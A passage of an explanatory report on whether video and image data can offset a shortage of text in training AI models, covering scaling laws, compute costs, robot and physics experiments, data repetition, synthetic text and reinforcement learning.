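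At 200 tokens per parameter, a model with 49 billion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's largest model uses per token, would need about 10 trillion image tokens. At the 1,024 tokens per picture that Chickering and colleagues used, that is about 10 billion pictures, slightly fewer than CommonPool holds. The best ratio also depends on the goal, and it was well below 200 for recognizing what a picture shows. With compute held fixed, training on twice the recommended data raised the loss by less than 0.5%, while training on too little did much more harm. Developers who are unsure should therefore choose a smaller model and more pictures.

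Developers of video models don't always have such measurements. *VideoFlexTok* (2026) assumes that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter carries over from text, and adds a run with four times as much data in case it doesn't.

In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured scaling on video from car cameras. At the French company Valeo's research laboratory, they trained models of up to 9 billion parameters to predict the next couple of seconds from a single frame, and fitted their scaling laws to the models with up to 1.1 billion. The loss that more training can remove shrank with an exponent of about 0.74, while the loss that a larger model can remove shrank with an exponent of only 0.21. If the two parts add up as in the ordinary scaling law, then for compute C the best amount of training grows as C^0.22 and the best model size as C^0.78, the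 reverse of what Tong and colleagues found for vision. A narrow subject such as driving may need less variety than the world's images, and training here includes repeated passes over the same footage.

Repeating footage did surprisingly little harm. Besnier and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and cut the pool of footage from 5,500 hours to 55, so that a 135-million-parameter model saw each clip about 200 times. Its loss rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They describe the loss as nearly flat, though the increase is about 80% of the reduction their fitted law predicts from doubling the model's size. The loss rose sharply only when the pool was cut to 5.5 hours.

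In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, by contrast, extra passes over a set of images were together worth at most one pass over new ones. Besnier and colleagues suggest that their method tolerates repetition because it adds different random noise on every pass, so no training example is exactly repeated. If that holds for varied footage, a limited supply of video would last much longer for models that remove noise than for models that predict a fixed sequence of codes.

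### What a visual token costs

Visual tokens use as much computation as text tokens, and video produces a great many of them. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, an hour of video comes to about 920,000 visual tokens, while a transcript of an hour of continuous speech has 7,500 to 12,000 tokens. For a model with 500 billion parameters, C = 6ND gives

Video: 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 920,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

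Transcript: 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 12,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

Training on the pictures therefore takes roughly 75 to 120 times as much compute as training on the words. The actual amount is higher, because 6ND leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with sequence length. Chen and colleagues add a term for this, and *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) also counts it, because longer clips increase the compute needed for every token. A separate encoder also adds compute.

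### A developer who runs short of text

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of good text and a model with 500 billion parameters. Training the model on this text takes 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations and uses 20 tokens per parameter, the usual optimum. The developer considers adding 10 trillion multimodal tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* puts both α and β at 0.34 for text. Because these exponents are equal, the penalties for a small model and for limited data are equal at the optimum, and the table below sets each to 100. Doubling the model size or the amount of text multiplies the corresponding penalty by 2^−0.34, or 0.79. The table uses a net exchange rate of 0.45 for interleaved documents, as implied by *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, and zero for video without words. The 0.45 is generous because the rate falls in larger runs.

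| Choice | Operations | Model penalty | Data penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 3 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Double the model | 6 × 10²⁵ | 79 | 100 | 179 |
| Second pass over the text, if as good as new | 6 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 79 | 179 |
| Add 10 trillion interleaved tokens | 6 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 88 | 188 |
| Add 10 trillion tokens of wordless video | 6 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Add the interleaved tokens and halve the model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 127 | 88 | 215 |
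| Swap half the text for interleaved tokens | 3 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 112 | 212 |

If the budget stays at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, adding multimodal tokens makes text performance worse. The developer has to shrink the model or drop text to make room for them, and either change raises text loss by more than the new tokens lower it. Replacing text with multimodal data could lower text loss only if each multimodal token reduced it more than a text token does, and no study has measured such an effect.

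If the compute budget doubles but the amount of text doesn't, adding interleaved documents helps, but less than a larger model or a second pass over the text. Each further doubling of the model helps less. Once the model has about 2.7 trillion parameters, more than five times the optimum for its text, doubling it again lowers the total by 12, the same as adding the interleaved documents. Beyond that size, the documents are the better use of computation, provided further passes over the text have also stopped helping. At an exchange rate of zero, wordless video never becomes the better use.

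These totals count only text loss, and a developer who also wants a model to understand pictures would choose differently. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* uses a formula to calculate the best mixture for a model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of 15 trillion tokens, giving text, images and audio equal importance. The developer has enough text to fill the whole budget, but the calculated mixture includes only 9.7 trillion text tokens, along with 2.6 passes over a trillion image tokens and 5.3 passes over half a trillion audio tokens.

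## What do models learn from video that they do not learn from text?

Models trained mainly on video learn to recognize movements, anticipate a person's next action and steer a robot arm towards a goal shown in a photograph. The best video generators can also solve some mazes and other visual puzzles without special training, though their videos often break simple laws of mechanics. Models learn these abilities poorly from text, but there is no sign that learning them from video has improved models' mathematics, coding or factual knowledge.

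### Navigation

Tong and colleagues found that adding video barely changed how well their models predicted text but clearly helped with navigation. They gave a model four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement command, and trained it to generate the camera's next frame. Each command was ordinary text containing three numbers: the distance forward, the distance sideways and the angle of the turn. Because the commands are text, a model that already processes text and generates images needs no new parts for this task.

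A planner can use such a model to choose a route to a place shown in a photograph. It tries 120 sequences of eight movements, each covering two seconds, and the model generates the frames that each sequence would produce. A measure called LPIPS scores how different the last frame of each sequence looks from the photograph, and the planner averages the five closest sequences. Tong and colleagues measured how far the planned path strayed from the robot's actual path.

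In one experiment, a model had already been trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings. Adding another 50 billion tokens of the same kind made its paths somewhat more accurate, but adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video without words helped more. Captioned images and plain text also helped, though less than video, so part of the benefit isn't specific to video.

More navigation data may have been a weak baseline. At four frames per second and 256 tokens per frame, 100 billion tokens correspond to about 27,000 hours of driving. Collections of robot recordings are usually far smaller, so the model probably trained on the same footage many times. The experiment may partly show that new video is better than repeated video.

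In a second experiment, the researchers kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1 to 25%. Accuracy levelled off once that share reached about 1%, or 2 billion tokens. The model apparently learned most of what it needed from general data, and used the navigation recordings mainly to learn what the commands meant. But it also learned about actions from the rest of the mixture, which included YouTube clips for which another model had described the physical action linking one moment to the next. The researchers had about 12 million of these clips.

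### Recognizing and anticipating movement

V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, learns without any text. During training, an encoder turns the visible parts of a partly hidden clip into lists of numbers called features. A second network predicts the features of the hidden parts. The correct answers come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that processes the whole clip. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the model ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

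Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested what the encoder had learned by freezing it and training a small classifier on its features. They did the same with other encoders. The table gives accuracy on Something-Something v2, where the task is to name what people do with objects in short clips, and on ImageNet, where the task is to name the object in a photograph.

| Encoder | Training data | Actions in clips (%) | Objects in photographs (%) |
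|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly video, no text | 75.3 | 84.6 |
| InternVideo2 | Video with text | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| DINOv2 | Images, no text | 50.7 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 49.9 | 88.0 |

The two image encoders scored about 50% on actions, although only one of them had trained with text. Both video encoders scored higher by about 20 points or more. This suggests that knowledge of movement comes from video and that captions on still images don't make up for the lack of it. The comparison favours V-JEPA 2, however, because its training data included clips from Something-Something v2 and the researchers selected YouTube scenes that resembled that collection and a few others. The encoders also trained on different amounts of data.

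Video training also helped V-JEPA 2 predict what someone in a kitchen would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL, an earlier system built on a large language model. V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when predicting further ahead.

Assran and colleagues found that increasing their collection from 2 million to 22 million video clips raised average accuracy on six classification tests by only one point. Training on selected YouTube scenes instead of unselected ones raised it by 1.4 points, so choosing the footage mattered at least as much as adding more of it.

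### Moving a robot arm

An encoder trained on video doesn't learn what a robot's commands do. Assran and colleagues therefore trained a second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on top of the frozen encoder, using less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The second model predicts the features of the next frame from the current frame and a command. Each command has three numbers for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

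The robot plans much as in the navigation experiment and uses no language model. It receives a photograph of the goal, searches for commands whose predicted outcome has features closest to the photograph's, carries out the first command and plans again.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy human operators. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings, then on the full collection from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of robot data came.

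| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) | Octo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Carry a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Carry a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

Each figure is based on only 20 attempts, so chance could easily move it by ten points. The robot also had more help than the table shows. In the pick-and-place task, it received three photographs in sequence, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. This may explain why it placed the cup more often than it grasped it in the simpler task. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

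The results don't show how much the million hours of internet video contributed, because Octo differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in design as well as in training data. Results from a third system suggest that a large amount of video isn't enough. Nvidia had trained Cosmos on 20 million hours, and Assran and colleagues adapted it to the same robot recordings. It reached the right position 80% of the time but never picked up an object and placed it. Cosmos generates video, which is slow, so it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though Cosmos considered a tenth as many candidates at each step. Some of the gap in performance between the two may therefore reflect less thorough planning by Cosmos.

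Later versions improved the encoder and then the part that predicts the effects of commands. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, report a 20-point gain in grasping with a real robot. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept that encoder fixed and trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They gave the robot only a photograph of the final result, so it had to work out the intermediate steps itself. For comparison, they tested two models that start from language and take written instructions.

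| Model | Goal | Grasp (%) | Lift (%) | Pick up and place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |

The model trained to predict video did much better at the two simpler tasks, but the language-based models did better at the one with the most steps. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, because a photograph and a sentence specify the goal differently. They also suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" rarely appears in its robot training data. If so, the problem was more with the instruction than with the movement.

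RoboJEPA's abilities appeared in a fairly regular order as training compute grew. In simulated kitchens, models could reach a position after about 10²⁰ operations, and could do it while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They began to get around obstacles at about 10²¹, and no model could push an object towards a target until about 10²². These amounts are small next to the 10²⁵ operations of DeepSeek's largest model, so computing power alone doesn't hold such systems back.

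The supply of suitable robot data may be. Zholus and colleagues fitted this law to prediction error:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the training compute, and E is the error that would remain however much compute a developer used. For real-robot video, E was 0.218. With the fitted values of the other constants, the curve gives an error of about 0.223 for the largest run, 2 or 3% above that limit. A larger model would therefore gain little with the same data and training method. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two did lower the limit.

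Changing a model's design can also help a lot. In a simulated test in *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded 35.2% of the time overall and never placed an object successfully. A different predictor that still represented the scene as a grid of patches raised the overall rate to 58.3%. Slot-JEPA, which predicts what will happen to separate objects, reached 86.1% overall and 76.7% on placing.

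### Skills copied from people

Video can also improve robots that rely on a language model. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that adding V-JEPA 2's features to one of these robot models raised its success rate by 7.4% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. On a real task, putting a yellow bowl on a plate, the combined model outperformed the original with a fifth of the robot recordings. Here video replaces scarce robot data, which costs much more to collect than text.

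Videos of people may teach a robot a behavior that is missing from its robot training data. According to *VLA-JEPA* (2026), π0 and π0.5 did not try again after failing to grasp an object, because their robot training data contained no second attempts. VLA-JEPA was also trained on videos of people, who often try again, and it reopened its gripper and made another attempt. The paper argues that this required learning when to repeat a grasp, not new knowledge of physics.

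This is a plausible example of a skill learned by watching, but the evidence is weak. The models differ in other ways, and each task had only ten trials. On one task, picking up a banana, VLA-JEPA and π0.5 both succeeded about half the time. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the second attempts from the human videos and retraining the same model.

### Puzzles solved by generating video

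Google's video generator Veo 3 can solve a maze by generating a clip in which a red dot slides to the exit. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on 62 kinds of task and measured its performance on seven of them more carefully. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction for each task, without training it on any of them. It could also outline objects, complete symmetrical patterns and show which things float.

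On mazes of five by five squares, Veo 3 found a valid route in at least one of ten attempts 78% of the time. Its predecessor, Veo 2, managed 14%. Ten attempts make a large difference. If every maze were equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per attempt would be enough to produce the 78%:

1 − (1 − 0.14)^10 ≈ 0.78

If some mazes were much easier than others, the rate per attempt would be higher. Either way, someone who relied on Veo 3 would need a separate method to recognize the correct answer.

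A language model may have produced some of the solutions. Google's service uses one to rewrite each instruction before it reaches the video generator, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To check the main spatial tasks, they gave the starting images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts pictures. It couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetrical patterns or a robot navigation task, so the video generator must have contributed to those.

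Text and image models can also solve mazes. When Wiedemer and colleagues drew the mazes with text characters, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on the small ones and fell behind only on nine-by-nine grids. Nano Banana, Google's image generator, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed on all the irregular ones. Generating a solution frame by frame seems to help most when a puzzle is large or hard to describe in text.

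Veo 3's results also depended on details unrelated to reasoning. Rewording the instruction changed its score on simple symmetrical shapes by 40 percentage points. It also separated objects from their background better when asked for a green background than for a white one. The researchers suggest this may be because green screens are common in film-making.

Later generators drew mazes more faithfully. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) tested several on five kinds of puzzle and scored both their fidelity to the maze and how well they followed the rules. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored between 95 and 97 for fidelity, and the stronger version of Veo 3.1 between 73 and 96. They were worse at following the rules, so a video could show an accurate maze with an illegal route through it. On mazes with traps, Veo 3.1 scored 82 for fidelity but only 1.5 for following the rules, and Sora 2 scored 3.9 for following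 the rules.

### Physical laws or familiar appearances?

A falling ball in a generated video can look right without obeying the law of gravity. Measuring its acceleration is difficult because nobody knows the scale of the scene. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this problem by putting two objects in each video and comparing them. Two blocks of different mass on identical slopes, for example, should reach the bottom together. For most tests, the score is

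S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (F₁ + F₂)

F₁ and F₂ are measurements that should be equal, and S is 1 when they are. If the blocks arrive after 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, S is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. For projectiles and for momentum, the score is the share of videos in which the correct object travels farther.

The researchers gave six generators the first frame of real experiments and a written description. These are the scores of the best three:

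| Test | Wan2.2, 14 billion | Gemini Omni | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating cylinders | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Sliding with friction | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Falling | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Pendulum | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Bouncing | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Projectiles | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Spring | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Momentum | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

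All six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, so a high score is a poor guide to whether a model gets the mechanics right. Larger models did better overall, but the 14-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Cosmos did worse than the 2-billion version on bouncing, falling and momentum.

The lowest scores probably don't measure knowledge of physics alone. A generator that chose at random which object travelled farther would be right about half the time, yet none of the generators tested scored above 0.08 on momentum. Most of those videos must have had other faults, perhaps collisions that never happened or blocks that didn't move. Thozhiyoor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't automatically separate malformed scenes from violations of a physical law. Both kinds of failure matter to someone who wants to use a generator as a simulator.

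Models that take in video and answer in words also did poorly on a test of mechanics. The test used real and simulated scenes, some of which broke a law of mechanics. Gemini 3 Flash judged 66% of the scenes correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 55% correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

A different experiment shows that a video model can learn a physical law if it trains on suitable footage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, further trained six video generators, including the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2, none of which could previously produce a normal swing. The training set was 5,206 simulated 12-second clips, about 17 hours in total, of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement as video and as numbers, and had to predict the lamp's movement. Nothing in their training stated a law of motion.

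The researchers tested three things. All six models learned that the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's own natural frequency. Five kept the lamp on the circular arc that a rigid rod allows. The hardest test was whether large swings took longer than small ones, as they do for a real pendulum:

T(θ) ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

A pendulum's period grows by 7.1% as the largest angle of its swing increases from 10 to 60 degrees. A model that had learned only the simple approximation for small swings would produce the same period at every angle. Five of the six models reproduced the longer period, although the effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training clips.

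The models could do this only if they had enough information about how the lamp was moving. Given two seconds of a real swing, the five models continued it correctly. Given a single frame of the lamp at 60 degrees, only Wan made it swing properly, and only in three runs out of four. Another model, Hunyuan, left the lamp hanging in mid-air. Hunyuan had learned the law, since it applied the law after two seconds of movement, but it failed to infer from one frame that the lamp was about to fall.

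Memorized clips are an unlikely explanation. When Li and colleagues halved, stopped or replaced the earthquake midway, the lamp in Wan's videos responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases, compared with 27 for the weakest model.

Together, the two studies suggest that learning to predict video can teach physical laws, but that the general video used so far hasn't taught them reliably. A Wan model scored 0.52 on *Principia*'s pendulums without extra training. The same kind of model reproduced fine details of a pendulum's motion after training on 17 hours of clips with a plain black background, a fixed camera and a single moving object. Most internet video has none of these advantages, and it is not yet known whether a model can learn the same laws from it at a much larger scale.

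### Questions that people find easy

The strongest models still make many of their simplest mistakes on visual tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text questions.

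The 73% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean models misread most pictures. The questions were also chosen from ones that some model had already got wrong, so known weaknesses appear more often than they would in ordinary use. The result is still a reason to look for better visual training, because reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed.

Other recent tests point to the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text in images and tracking moving objects, also found that models consistently fail at tasks people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted models' mistakes by type and compared models answering directly with the same models working in an agent loop, which lets them take several steps. The loop reduced misidentifications of objects, people or roles from 181 to 147. But cases where the models mistook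 things that overlap in a picture for things that line up in space only fell from 102 to 101.

Video might help with that last kind of error, because a moving camera reveals which objects are near and which are far, but none of these tests shows that it would. The models already train on many images, and the cause could be the encoder or the way training rewards answers, in which case more footage wouldn't solve the problem.

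### What text teaches about the visual world

Models also learn some visual knowledge from text. Adding text data improved image generation in experiments by Tong and colleagues, though part of that gain is unsurprising because a model must understand a written description to follow it.

Their experiment with questions about images is more telling. One model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions and answers. Models that trained on only 20 billion of these tokens beat it, whether their other 80 billion tokens were captioned images, unlabelled video or even plain text.

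Text can also teach models about the physical world, because people write constantly about what things look like, where they are and what happens when someone drops them. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of kitchens needs fewer pictures to learn where to expect the sink. This makes it harder to tell how much of a video-trained system's ability comes from video. Veo 3 takes written instructions, Tong and colleagues trained on as much text as visual data, and π0.5 starts from a language model. V-JEPA 2's robot planner is the clearest case of an ability learned without language, but its tasks are among the simplest.

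### Mathematics, coding and facts

None of the gains from video described here has extended to mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. V-JEPA 2 can't answer written questions without a language model. When Assran and colleagues connected it to one, the combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, but the questions in that test are about the contents of videos. Veo 3's Sudoku solutions, the nearest thing to mathematics in its results, probably came from the language model that rewrites its instructions.

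This agrees with Wu and colleagues' comparison of real and blank images, in which real images barely changed average scores on general tests that included mathematics and coding.

Video may not help with mathematics and programming because little of what they require is visible. A recording of a falling stone can teach a model to predict when a stone will land, but the proof of a theorem about falling bodies is written text. Lectures and programming tutorials contain mathematics and code, but mostly in their speech and on-screen text, which a developer can extract without training a model on the images.

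## What have developers used as text has grown scarce?

Developers have added images and video mainly so that their models can interpret them, and text is still the larger part of most training mixtures they have described. Developers and outside analysts attribute little of the recent gains in mathematics and coding to images. They mostly credit reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, along with better-chosen text and more efficient training.

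### How much visual data goes into a model

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that images made up 10 to 40% of the training data for multimodal models. Its examples were 37% for Meta's Chameleon, 17% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL and an unconfirmed 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers included images so that models could understand and generate pictures. Epoch AI expected them to keep doing so, because a model that can read a screen can also operate a web browser. But it said visual data would not expand the total supply by much unless its share became far greater than that of text, and the share was well below that level in all three models.

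The best-described recent case is Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot started from Kimi K2, a finished text model, and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens, mixing text and visual data in a constant ratio. The data included illustrated documents, video and screenshots of computer operating systems. Moonshot chose it to train the model's visual abilities for office work, because it wanted a model that could carry out long tasks with software tools and write code to match a picture or video.

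Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 Kimi model from Moonshot as an example of late fusion. By the usual definition they are right, since the model was built on Kimi K2, which had already trained on some 15 trillion tokens of text before vision was added. Moonshot describes the model as natively multimodal, with vision added early, but that is true only of the second half of its training.

In Moonshot's small-scale tests, the best mixture was 10% visual. If the full run kept that share, about 1.5 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens were visual, or 5% of the 30 trillion in the two stages together. (Training the image encoder took another trillion.) At 256 tokens per picture, 1.5 trillion tokens is about 6 billion pictures, less than half of CommonPool. The other 13.5 trillion tokens, nine tenths of the extra training, would have been new or repeated text, even though Moonshot calls high-quality human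 data "increasingly limited".

Moonshot's encoder averages each group of four consecutive frames, which lets the model process videos four times as long. This makes sense if neighbouring frames are largely redundant, but it also means a given stock of footage yields only a quarter as many visual tokens.

By contrast, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained Emu3.5, a model it released in 2025, on more than 10 trillion tokens taken mainly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. The academy wanted a model that generates pictures and predicts how scenes continue, so its choice is good evidence that video is useful for those purposes but weak evidence that video can replace text in training a general language model.

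### Moonshot's tests of text ability

Moonshot compared three ways of adding visual data. The table gives average scores on text and image tests.

| Visual data begins | Visual share from then on | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 | 25.8 | 43.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 40.7 |
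| After 80% of training | 50% | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 39.0 |

Visual data made up 10% of the whole run for one model, 20% of half the run for another and 50% of a fifth of the run for the third. All three therefore trained on the same amount of it, so the comparison is about timing. Starting early was better for vision and a little better for text, which agrees with what Han and colleagues found in controlled experiments. But none of the three models trained on text alone, so we can't tell from these scores whether the visual data helped or slightly hurt performance on text.

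Moonshot's stronger claim concerns a later stage. After pretraining, it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The tasks all required pictures. They included counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems with diagrams. Scores on three text-only tests rose:

| Text-only test | Before (%) | After (%) |
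|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2, long documents | 56.7 | 58.9 |

*Kimi K2.5* suggests that practice at extracting information from charts reduced the model's uncertainty on similar questions in text. That may be true, but any kind of reinforcement learning might have produced the same gain, and the comparison doesn't include a second model given the same amount of training on text problems. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is about four more correct answers.

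At another stage of training, Moonshot used text to make up for a lack of good visual data. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model on worked examples of the behaviour they want. Moonshot used only text examples of handling images by writing Python commands, and the model then used visual tools successfully. In preliminary experiments, adding examples with pictures made the model much worse at visual tasks, possibly because good examples of that kind were hard to find.

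### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to reuse it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated text helps. For the same amount of computation, training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but further passes helped less and less.

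Their formula has the same form as the one for repeated images. All the extra passes over the same text could together be worth at most about 15.4 passes over new data, compared with 1.00 for images.

| Passes over the data | Value for text | Value for images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 2.00 |

The two columns come from different studies, and the models in the image study may overfit repeated data faster, but the gap is large. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of good text can get the equivalent of 37 trillion by training on it four times, which is about as much as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Repeating text is therefore a much better option than adding images for developers who care only about text.

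Villalobos and colleagues estimated that demand for text would reach supply in 2028. Their estimate already allowed for up to five passes over the same text, so repeating text does not postpone the shortage they forecast.

Stricter filtering also requires more repetition. A developer that keeps only the best twentieth of a web collection needs twenty passes over it to fill a training run that the whole collection would have filled in one. By the formula, those twenty passes are worth about as much as twelve passes' worth of new text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, cite later work in which dozens of passes over a small, excellent collection gave worse results than training on a larger one of lower average quality. They suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless material, and that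 large models can learn from almost anything remotely useful. If so, the largest developers have more usable text than the usual filtering rates suggest.

### Text written by models

A developer can also have one model write training text for the next. The mildest version is rephrasing, in which a model restates an existing passage in several ways. The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* summarizes a training recipe that appears to be Kimi K2's. It reports that training on rephrased passages about knowledge and mathematics worked better than training repeatedly on the originals. This is probably because a model can memorize the wording of a repeated passage but has to predict the same facts afresh when the wording changes. Rephrasing provides more text to train on but adds no new facts.

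Writing new material is more ambitious and costs more. Epoch AI estimated the cost for a developer who wants to train a new model with ten times the computation of an existing one that has N parameters. Under the compute-optimal rule, the new model has √10 times as many parameters. Training it on one token takes

6 × √10 × N ≈ 19N operations

The older model needs 2N operations to write a token. Epoch AI assumes that it must reason at length to write well enough, which multiplies the cost by ten:

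10 × 2N = 20N operations

Generating the training set therefore takes about as much computation as training on it, which doubles the total. That increase seems modest compared with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computation to simulate games for the program as to train it.

The assumption about quality is the weak point. According to Epoch AI, the benefit of longer reasoning usually levels off once it uses 10 to 100 times as much computation, and models trained largely on other models' output may stagnate or get worse. When Epoch AI wrote this in 2024, nobody had shown that the method worked at scale in pretraining a leading model. Developers have since used a great deal of synthetic text, including about 10 trillion tokens in the K2-Horizon project. Patel and Han also assume that the leading companies use it widely.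 They call it a crucial question whether synthetic text can enlarge a training set without harming the model, but they did not test this.

Training on model-generated text is safest where a program can reject wrong answers. A developer can generate many solutions to a coding problem or an equation and keep only those that pass the tests or match the known result. This filtering doesn't work for an essay on the causes of a war, because no comparable test exists.

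### Problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning makes fuller use of the same advantage. Developers give a model problems whose answers can be checked, and the model can attempt each one many times and learn from the difference between its successes and failures. Developers therefore need far less human writing for the same amount of training. The method is best suited to problems in mathematics and programming.

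Some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning works comes from models that improved without better pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He explained that they leave out the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic builds from many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149.

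These comparisons are somewhat loose, because Anthropic ran the tests under different settings and reinforcement learning is only one thing developers can change after pretraining. But a ten-point gain with no change in loss is hard to explain by more text or images in pretraining.

The timing of recent progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024, but the April date was estimated by fitting a trend and could easily be off by a few months.

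The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. Some observers attribute the second acceleration to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. This is simpler because one cause accounts for both accelerations, but the dates alone can't rule out the AI-agent explanation.

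The blogger willdepue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that OpenAI leads in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity because each assigned research teams to collect high-quality text on its subject for the later part of pretraining and to build custom tasks for reinforcement learning. This explanation does not involve images. willdepue expects the relief from the text shortage to be temporary, because developers are now running short of hard problems too. The post puts spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year, much of which pays experts to write new tasks.

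Reinforcement learning has changed what is scarce. A developer can buy a difficult tax accounting problem from an accountant, but no one can commission another internet's worth of public text. One commenter on willdepue's essay doubts that most large companies with valuable private records will let AI developers keep those records, and proposes models that learn on the companies' own premises instead.

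### More ability from the same data

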